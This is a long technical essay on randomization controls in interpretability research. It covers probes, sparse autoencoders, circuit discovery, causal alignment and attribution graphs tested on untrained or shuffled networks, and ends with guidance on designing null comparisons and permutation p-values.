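A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But that can be true of an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear probe on an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's word embeddings, and compared it with ELMo's two trained layers. (The control accuracies follow from the other two columns.)

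| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A selectivity of 20.6 would look respectable for a trained network. Here it probably reflects the embeddings, which are trained and built from each word's letters, so they can encode clues such as the ending "-ing". Selectivity compares two tasks on the same network, so showing what training the LSTM contributed requires a second network.

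A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM, 96.6% against 96.3%. Hewitt and Liang argue that the gap in selectivity is more informative, because a probe on the second layer can't rely as heavily on word identity and must use something the network has computed. That seems right, but nearly all of the gap comes from lower accuracy on the control task. The same linear probe memorizes less well when words are harder to tell apart, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

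*Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with its own probe, which reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the paper, although another test there ranked the probe as the most selective. The paper attributes the problem to the assumption that the representation can't encode a random task, so any success on it must come from the probe alone.

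An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule to fit the labels gives a longer code, even if its final accuracy is high. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tested this measure on Hewitt and Liang's data and probes, and argues that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't require tuning the probe.

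### Probes on untrained networks

A year before Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that probes do surprisingly well on LSTMs with random weights. They tested part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging, which has 1,327 tags describing how a word combines with its neighbours. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, the type that Hewitt and Liang later found to be very good at memorizing.

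Zhang and Bowman also varied the amount of labelled text used to train the probe. The table gives the accuracy for the first layer of an untrained LSTM and for the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag.

| Task | Share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
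| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| CCG supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| CCG supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| CCG supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled text, the untrained LSTM is only 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of that text, the gaps grow to 20 and 23 points, and the untrained LSTM falls below the baseline.

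Zhang and Bowman proposed that a random LSTM's activations encode the neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word. In "I love NLP", for example, a probe given the activations at "NLP" would have to output "I". Probes on the untrained LSTMs beat those on every trained one. If tagging depended only on word identity, the untrained LSTMs should have done better at tagging too, so the trained networks must have encoded other useful information.

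However, an untrained network does not always score lowest. With all the labels, LSTMs trained to reproduce their input sentence reached at most 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained network's 93.7%, but with 1% of the labels they beat it. A researcher who tested only one amount of labeled data could have concluded either that training the LSTMs helped or that it hurt, depending on the amount.

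### Recent probes on language models

These results come from LSTMs, which transformers have long since replaced, but control tasks are still in use. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) applied them to BERT and a small version of Llama, and control accuracy was clearly lower than real accuracy on all five tasks.

Many recent studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with probes on 13 language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The probes sorted cases into three classes by the state of the evidence. They scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, which is chance level for three classes.

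This control is much weaker than a control task. Shuffling across examples leaves no rule that carries over to new ones, so even a probe with a huge capacity to memorize should score at chance on the test set. A higher score would expose a fault such as test examples leaking into the training set. A score at chance doesn't reveal whether the probe relied on individual words or whether the answer was visible in the text. (It also differs from the label shuffling that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps, where they retrained the whole network.)

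A researcher can train a classifier on the text alone to check whether the labels can be predicted without the model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the activations with TF-IDF features, which count short strings of letters and give more weight to the rarer ones. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe on the activations to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 points in one of its tests. I find this text-only control more informative than shuffled labels for most claims about what a model represents.

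Randomized labels can also control for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

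*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to models that track a changing state, such as the parity of a sequence. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves patterns that depend only on position. On a bracket-matching task, predicting from position alone gives an accuracy of 0.2423. The control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while the real probes reached 1.000.

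*Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes 32 training checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model for categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One control accounts for several shortcuts at once by shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length, vector norm and type. The paper uses 20 shuffles for each category, so a result passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20.

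In addition to shuffling labels, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains its probes on random embeddings. But probes on a random-weight version of a current large language model are hard to find in published work. The frozen baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also used a trained language model for sparse probing. Most of these controls can therefore show that a probe's performance reflects more than chance, position or vocabulary, but not how much of that performance could be achieved with an untrained transformer.

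### Shuffled data for dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to shuffle, but a researcher can scramble the text, the activations or the pairing between latents and descriptions. Each option removes a different kind of structure:

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the tokens within each text | Which words occur, and how often | Word order, phrases and grammar | Available but not reported |
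| Shuffle each activation coordinate across samples | The distribution of each coordinate | All relations between coordinates | Available but not reported |
| Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | The mean, and the variance in every direction | Clusters, sparse features and heavy tails | Reported only for simpler matching |
| Give latents the wrong descriptions | The latents, the wording of the descriptions and the scorer | The link between a latent and its description | Scores at chance |

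Permuting tokens turns "the dog chased the cat" into something like "cat the chased dog the". A latent for "vegetables" should survive this, while a latent for house numbers in European addresses should mostly disappear. The control would show how much of a dictionary depends on single words or on a text's general topic. But scrambled text is unusual input for a trained network, so some latents might disappear because the network is behaving strangely. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) avoids this problem in a related control for comparing two dictionaries, which leaves the text unchanged and takes one dictionary's active latents from a different position.

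Another control shuffles each coordinate of the activations separately across tokens. If three tokens have activations (3, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 0), shuffling might give (1, −2), (3, 0) and (0, 1). Each coordinate keeps the same set of values, but a feature that raised both coordinates together is gone. Superposed features are directions across many coordinates, so a dictionary that found them should do much worse on the shuffled data.

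The result would depend on the choice of axes. If one coordinate is nearly always zero and occasionally very large, shuffling preserves that sparsity, and an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. One could also shuffle along the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. This roughly preserves the covariance of the original data, so it tests only for structure beyond covariance.

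### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A matched Gaussian removes that additional structure completely. One measures the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real activations and draws new samples

x = μ + Ag, with AAᵀ = Σ

where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so these samples contain nothing else for an autoencoder to find.

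Heap and colleagues used Gaussian data in their toy experiments and for word vectors, but they describe matching only the mean and variance. Their control with random embeddings is a different test, because the noise passes through trained layers. Nobody appears to have published a Gaussian control that matches the full covariance of a transformer's activations.

The difference matters when a few directions hold most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that very large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. A dictionary that reconstructs this component well can therefore explain nearly all the variance while reconstructing everything else poorly. In one case they report, a dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

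A matched Gaussian would have the same dominant direction, so an autoencoder could reach 99.9% on this pure noise with two latents, one for each sign. Independent noise with the same average variance in every coordinate would be far harder to reconstruct, so the real activations would look full of sparse structure by comparison.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in a second run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The same step would make the Gaussian comparison more informative by restricting it to the variance that is hard to explain.

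An autoencoder can also learn many latents from data with little structure. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers data from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Two latents, one pointing at each cloud, would describe this data ideally. The paper argues that a wide autoencoder would still reach a lower loss with far more than two latents, whatever the sparsity penalty and amount of data, because the extra latents fit the spread within each cloud. The number of latents in a dictionary therefore doesn't show how many features the data has.

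High explained variance doesn't require superposed features. *stefanhex's shortform* reports an informal experiment that grouped activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. The post doesn't present this as evidence for or against autoencoders. Running the same clustering on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much of the 72% to 87% comes from covariance alone.

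### Wrong descriptions and wrong partners

Giving a latent the wrong description tests the scorer. If a scorer can identify the active passages without a useful description, the auto-interpretability score partly measures something other than the description's quality. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tried random descriptions, which scored at chance, so their scorer passed this test.

That result applies to their pipeline, and others may have flaws that theirs lacks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which could let a scorer do well whatever the description says. Giving the scorer wrong descriptions is an easy way to check for these shortcuts, since a scorer that relies on them would still score high.

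A completely wrong description is an easy case, though. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) made smaller changes. It removed some of a concept's correct labels, which makes the explanation too narrow, or added labels where they didn't belong, which makes it too broad. A good measure should fall both times. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did, for the last layer of an image classifier trained on photographs of places:

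| Measure | After removing labels | After adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| F1 | 56.8% | 98.9% |
| AUC | 99.1% | 59.4% |
| Correlation | 99.1% | 99.4% |

AUC detected missing labels almost every time, but extra labels little more than half the time. Such a metric could score completely wrong descriptions at chance and still give a high score to a description that is much too broad.

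Researchers can also shuffle which latent each activation belongs to. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reassigns each latent's activations to another latent, using the same random permutation for every input. Sparsity and the activation values stay the same, but reconstruction gets worse. This shows that the decoder's directions matter, but it is a weak test. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder would also reconstruct worse after the shuffle, because its encoder was trained to use those particular directions.

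A more demanding version permutes the matches between two trained dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether matched latents from different training runs have matching effects on an image model's output. In its three settings, 54 (11%), 230 (45%) and 356 (70%) of 512 matched pairs passed. With the same dictionaries but randomly paired latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Chance can't explain the matches that passed, but as the paper notes, the control doesn't test whether training the decoder produced them.

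## Circuits and causal alignments tested on random networks

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations, circuit discovery and causal alignment change the network's internals and measure the effect on its output. Controls on untrained networks only partly support the idea that this makes false findings less likely. An untrained network can't do the task and should contain no mechanism to find, but both methods search through many possible interventions for the ones that work best, and a search with enough freedom can get the right outputs from a network that has learned nothing.

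### How automated circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery starts with a task that has a predictable answer. In the indirect-object task, the prompt might be "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the network should continue with "Juana". In the induction task, the prompt might be "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the network should continue with "ley", which followed "Durs" earlier in the prompt.

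The researcher then treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes if the second reads the output of the first. A circuit is a subset of the edges. To run a circuit alone, the researcher keeps the activations on its edges and overwrites those on all other edges with zeros or with values from a corrupted prompt that mentions different people.

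Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for such a subset. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time and measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full network's:

D = Σ P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the full network's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the circuit's. D is the KL divergence between them, which is zero when the predictions are identical. If removing an edge raises D by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. With a threshold of 0.05 and a current D of 0.10, ACDC drops an edge whose removal raises D to 0.12 and keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.30.

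The researchers tried ACDC on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be 18 or higher. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two existing methods. The first, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn which heads and MLPs to switch off. The second, head importance scoring, estimates each component's effect from gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

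### Circuits in a scrambled network

For a randomization check in the same paper, Conmy and colleagues made a "reset network" by shuffling the query, key and value weights among the heads of each layer and also shuffling the MLP offsets. Query and key weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and value weights determine what it copies from them. After the shuffle, a head may attend to tokens using one head's weights and write its result using another's. Average activation sizes stay about the same, but the network can no longer do the task.

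This scrambling is milder than the one Bricken and colleagues used, because it moves each head's weight matrices intact and leaves the trained embeddings unchanged. A reset network therefore lacks the circuit but keeps many of its learned parts.

The main comparison used the induction task and a two-layer transformer with 305 edges and no MLPs. All three methods searched for subgraphs that matched the trained network's predictions, first in the trained network and then in the reset one. A close match in the reset network would mean that a method had built an apparent induction circuit inside a network that can't do induction.

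All three methods came much closer to the target on the trained network. But subnetwork probing and head importance scoring also made progress on the reset network when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing made some progress when it used activations from corrupted prompts instead. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone than the third to finding circuits that don't exist.

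One possible reason is that the heads of a scrambled network add arbitrary vectors to the residual stream. Zeroing the heads removes this interference and leaves the direct path from the embedding to the output, whose weights are still trained, so the predictions could improve without any circuit. Replacing a head's output with its value on a corrupted prompt only swaps one arbitrary vector for another, so it should help less. The paper doesn't test this. It reports that zeroing gave lower divergences on both networks and suggests that it disrupts heads that work against the right answer. This explanation fits a trained network better than a scrambled one.

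The number of candidate circuits also matters. A graph with 305 edges has 2³⁰⁵ subgraphs, or about 10⁹², and some will match the trained network's predictions by chance. A method that searches them thoroughly can find these matches, just as the large probe could memorize Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

The choice of score can make this worse. On the indirect-object task, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the network's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. When Conmy and colleagues optimized this directly, some subgraphs scored above 15, while the full GPT-2 small scores about 4. A subgraph that does the task far better than the network can't be an accurate account of how the network does it. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalizes any departure from the network's predictions, including an improvement.

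### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A second control keeps the trained network and randomizes which edges are in the circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a given size. They tested whether a published circuit reproduced the network's task scores better than at least 90% of random circuits would. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

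The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights were compiled from a short program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand, for induction, the indirect-object task, the greater-than task with years, and the "docstring" task, which is predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the network's edges, and the other two discovered circuits outperformed even random circuits with 90%. Larger random circuits are harder to beat because they are more likely to contain the discovered circuit. If a discovered circuit fully accounts for the network's behavior on a task, a random circuit should match it only about as often as the random circuit contains it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit.

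Shi and colleagues also ran three strict tests of what a perfect circuit would do, and two tests of what happens when one removes the circuit. Both compiled circuits passed all three strict tests. These are the results for the discovered circuits:

| Test | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit and the full network outperform each other equally often | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
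| Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to its original ones | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Every edge in the circuit matters | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Removing the circuit hurts more than removing random edges outside it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Removing the circuit hurts more than removing random edges from the whole network | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

(The paper's caption for the strict tests says a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis, but rejection means failure in these tests, and the text treats the ticks as passes.)

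Testing whether every edge in a circuit matters requires a null model of a useless edge. To build one, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. Removing an edge that matters should have a larger effect. In the docstring network, removing an added edge had almost no effect, so a circuit edge could pass with a tiny effect. Even so, the researchers could delete a few of the circuit's edges without harm. They could delete about 20% of the indirect-object circuit and about half of the greater-than circuit.

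Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass only means that the test detected no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss real departures.

The removal tests also have a flaw. For the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, overwriting the whole network with values from a corrupted prompt did less damage than overwriting the circuit alone. This didn't happen when the researchers overwrote the values with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

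This evidence supports their conclusion that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks, but it doesn't show whether a search would find an equally impressive circuit where none exists. An algorithm that picks edges to keep divergence low will usually find a circuit that beats random ones, even in a reset network. Beating random circuits on the prompts used in the search is therefore weak evidence for an automatically discovered circuit, and a reset network is the more informative control.

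### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal alignment starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, with one internal variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is the second name if the order is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA. In the mango sentence, the order is Juana, Kristi, Kristi, so the variable is ABBA and the answer is "Juana".

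Suppose we take the variable's value from another sentence, where it is ABAB, and use it when running the algorithm on the mango sentence. The algorithm then answers "Kristi". If the network works this way, some part of its internal state should play the variable's role, and an interchange intervention on that part should also make the network answer "Kristi".

A network rarely stores such a variable in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ, which translates an activation vector into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. To intervene, they translate the activations for both sentences, copy the variable's coordinates from one to the other, and translate back with the inverse map φ⁻¹.

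For example, suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons. On the first input their values are (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. On the second input they are (0, 2), with a sum of 2. Copying the second input's sum into the first while keeping the first's difference gives (2, 0). Neither neuron has the value it had on either input, so copying neurons one at a time would not have found the variable.

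Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map φ by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's answer after an intervention as often as possible. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on test examples after which the network gives that answer. RAVEL, the editing benchmark for autoencoders, copies values between inputs in a similar way.

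Most researchers restrict φ to rotations and other orthogonal maps, which are linear. The formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, so Sutter and colleagues tested what happens when it can be nonlinear.

### Perfect alignment before any training

For the indirect-object task, the non-linear maps were reversible neural networks with up to eight layers. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and intervened in the middle layer when comparing sizes. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task when trained. Yet the non-linear maps gave perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

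The small models aligned less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the small models' activations spread along only a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information. A researcher who used this score to identify the trained small model would pick the untrained one.

The team repeated the analysis on the 410-million-parameter model at many points in training. The model starts to do the task around step 3,000.

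| Alignment map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

A second experiment used a small MLP and the task of deciding, for four vectors, whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With the most complex map, a random MLP reached over 80%. In the trained MLP, the intermediate variables were much harder to manipulate with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would usually count as a finding about where the network performs its computation. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

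### How a map can do the network's work

Three facts about random networks explain the perfect scores. The first is that a randomly initialized transformer gives different inputs different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1, assuming activations are computed without rounding. A powerful enough map can therefore recover the names in the sentence and their order from the activations.

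Second, for each possible answer, there is usually some activation vector that makes the later layers output it. Those layers compute a fixed function, even if an arbitrary one, so the map can learn which vectors lead to "Juana" and which to "Kristi".

Third, the intervention lets the map change the network's output. If nothing is copied, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the random network gives its usual useless answer. But the map can mix details of a particular sentence into the coordinates that represent the variable. When those coordinates come from another sentence, the combination matches no activation vector that the network ever produces, so the inverse map can send it to any vector, including one that yields the right answer.

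The map has then learned the task, and the network supplies only a readable copy of the input and a fixed way of turning vectors into words. Large probes have the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues compare the two. They also note that CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, had already applied control tasks, the idea behind selectivity, to causal methods.

They also proved that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, some map aligns the two. One assumption is that the network already solves the task, which is necessary because the map can't change the network's answer without an intervention. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the random language models, and the evidence for those comes from the experiments.

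In practice, training may not find a perfect map even when one exists. For the MLP task, Sutter and colleagues tried to align the network with an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, but accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. They think their maps lacked the capacity to align it, since the network's activations seem to contain the vector.

The indirect-object maps also had low interchange-intervention accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The perfect scores therefore depend on names the map saw during training, even though the test sentences were new. Testing on new names takes much less compute than training a map on a random network, and it would have revealed this memorization.

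### What a linear map leaves out

A rotation only determines which directions are copied. It can't compute the answer from a sentence and encode it in a new vector, so the later layers have to do the rest of the computation. This is probably why the linear map's accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose only as the model learned the task.

The protection isn't complete. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests they too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also point out that earlier studies sometimes found above-chance accuracy when applying causal methods to random networks.

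*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way that copying along a single direction can mislead. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 when a variable is true and −1 when it is false, but has no effect on the output. The second coordinate is always 0 on normal inputs, but would change the output if it moved. Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a "false" input, (−1, 0), into a "true" one, (1, 0), gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved, although the network never used that coordinate to represent the variable.

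This construction doesn't require training, so an untrained network could contain such a pair of coordinates by chance. That might explain some of the above-chance scores on random networks, though no one has shown that it does. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention and depend on the definition of causality.

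Restricting φ to linear maps also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, meaning a set of directions. Suppose instead that a variable is true when two coordinates have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No single direction separates the true cases from the false. A linear map that copies one direction would miss the variable, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

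The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss what the network computes, while an unrestricted one can find an algorithm the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear maps followed training more closely, but they say they can't justify this formally. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to believe the hypothesis holds for the variable in question, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

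### Several explanations for one network

A method that correctly fails on random networks may still not give a unique explanation of a trained one. For example, two different algorithms can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accepts either. The algorithms always give the same answers, so only a network's internal steps could show which one it uses.

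Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether standard criteria settle such questions. They trained small MLPs on simple Boolean functions like this one so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the criteria. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces.

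A random control can't remove this ambiguity, because all the explanations in this experiment fit a network that did learn. How far the result extends to large language models is unknown, because nobody can list every candidate explanation for models that large. A mild form of the problem appears in the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, where the greater-than circuit and a version with half its edges were about equally faithful to GPT-2 small.

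### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt whose main nodes are transcoder latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds one by replacing each MLP with a transcoder and adding an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. It then computes the direct effect of each active latent on later latents and on the output. The paper limits this computation to the 7,500 most influential latents and prunes weak nodes and edges to make the graph readable.

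Because of the error terms, the replacement network behaves exactly like the original on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are. If an MLP outputs (2, 1) and a good transcoder gives (1.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). If a random transcoder gives (−4, 3), the error term is (6, −2), and the total is still (2, 1). The replacement also matches when the original network is random. The share of the effect that passes through the latents rather than the error terms is a better guide to the transcoders' quality than this match.

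Nobody appears to have published a random-weight control for attribution graphs, although work in 2026 has compared them with other baselines. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the graphs to image generators and tested whether they pick better latents for an edit than co-activation, which selects latents that are active together. The edits tried to correct a colour prior, the default colour that a generator tends to give an object. On the generator SD3.5-medium, edits using latents chosen with the graph corrected the prior more often and destroyed the object less often, but they still destroyed about a third of the objects.

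That result is evidence that the graph carries causal information beyond co-activation. It doesn't show whether the latents are more than arbitrary directions, and *DifFRACT* notes that the graphs' usefulness depends on this. *DifFRACT* checks the latents by inspecting the examples that activate each one most strongly, but many latents from Heap and colleagues' random networks could also pass that check.

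In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups a graph's latents and labels the groups, which researchers otherwise do by hand. The paper tests this pipeline on 15 reference graphs from one model. For a set of questions about capital cities, it also compares graphs made of transcoder latents with graphs made of ordinary MLP neurons. This comparison can show which kind of unit gives clearer graphs, but both kinds come from a trained network.

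This pipeline would need its own control, because the grouping ignores how influence flows between latents. Shuffling a graph's edges would presumably leave its groups unchanged, so sensible groups aren't evidence that the connections are right. A graph from a random network would also test the labels. The random network's transcoders would probably have many latents for single words, and a language model might easily arrange "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" into a plausible story even if the network had never learned that Austin is the capital of Texas.

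## Designing a randomization check and reading its result

A randomization check needs a specific claim to test. "The autoencoder works well" is too vague, but "training the network's layers made these latents easy to describe" makes clear what to randomize (the layers) and what to leave alone (the text, the architecture and the scoring pipeline).

The researcher then chooses a score, makes several random versions, and runs the same pipeline on each with the same amount of tuning. They report the gap between the real score and the random scores, and how much the random scores vary.

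### Matching the null to the claim

The common nulls answer different questions because they leave different things intact:

| Null | Claim it tests | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | Training the network produced the result | The architecture, the text and a fixed embedding for each token |
| Re-randomized weights with matched scale | The learned arrangement of the weights matters, not just their size | The architecture, the text, a fixed embedding for each token, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
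| Re-randomized layers with kept embeddings | The layers learned something the embeddings don't already contain | The trained embeddings and unembedding, the text, and the scale of the layers' weights |
| Random dictionary | Training the autoencoder found better directions than a random choice would | The trained network, its activations and any part of the autoencoder that still trains |
| Shuffled labels | A probe's accuracy comes from a real relation between activations and labels | The trained network, its activations and the frequency of each label |

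An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of what to randomize matters. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Probes on the trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When those embeddings passed through random layers, probes on the last layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

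This result supports only the claim that the layers add some geographical information. It doesn't test whether the network learned geography at all, because the embeddings are also trained and already contain much of that information. Randomizing the embeddings too would test this, and would presumably give a much larger gap.

Some randomizations preserve everything the method depends on. The same paper lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null, but an autoencoder retrained on rotated activations should find the same latents in rotated directions, because multiplying the activations by a matrix preserves their sparse code. Rotation is a better null for claims about individual neurons, since it mixes the neurons together and leaves the rest of the structure unchanged.

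### Why weight scale matters

Heap and colleagues matched the size of their random weights to that of the trained weights because weight size may affect how activations grow through the residual stream.

Each Pythia layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the size of its output depends mainly on its weights. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1 and each of 24 random layers adds a vector in an unrelated direction. If each added vector has length 0.1, their sum has a length of about 0.1 × √24 = 0.49, and the final activation has a cosine of 0.90 with the embedding. If each has length 1, their sum has a length of about 4.9, and the cosine falls to 0.20. The token is much easier to recover from the first network, even though both are untrained.

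Scale also affects how a head divides its attention, because doubling the query and key weights quadruples the attention scores (ignoring offsets). Two tokens that score 0.5 and 0 get 62% and 38% of the attention, but when the scores quadruple to 2 and 0, they get 88% and 12%. A random network with larger weights therefore concentrates its attention on fewer tokens at each position.

Matching the mean and variance of the weights doesn't remove every difference in scale. A trained matrix can stretch a few directions much more than the rest, while independent random values with the same variance tend to stretch directions more evenly. The size of the activations and the share of variance along their leading directions are therefore worth measuring in both networks, because a large difference in either could explain a gap in their results.

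### How many random versions to draw

A single random network could score unusually high or low by luck. Repeating the randomization B times gives a permutation p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The calculation supposes that the real network is just another draw from the random family, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real score as one of the draws. Without it, a real network that outscored three random ones would get p = 0, even though three draws cannot completely rule out luck.

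With three random networks, the p-value cannot fall below 1/4 = 0.25, however far the real network outperforms them. With 19, it can reach 1/20 = 0.05, but only if the real network beats all of them. If one random network matches the real one, p rises to 2/20 = 0.10. With 99, p is still 5/100 = 0.05 when four random networks match or beat the real one.

A p-value of 0.25 doesn't always mean weak evidence. If three random networks score 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 and the trained one scores 0.90, the gap is 40 times the standard deviation of the random scores, and luck is not a plausible explanation. The p-value depends only on how the scores rank, not on the size of the gap. This makes it safe to use when the shape of the null distribution is unknown, but researchers should also report the gap and the spread of the random scores.

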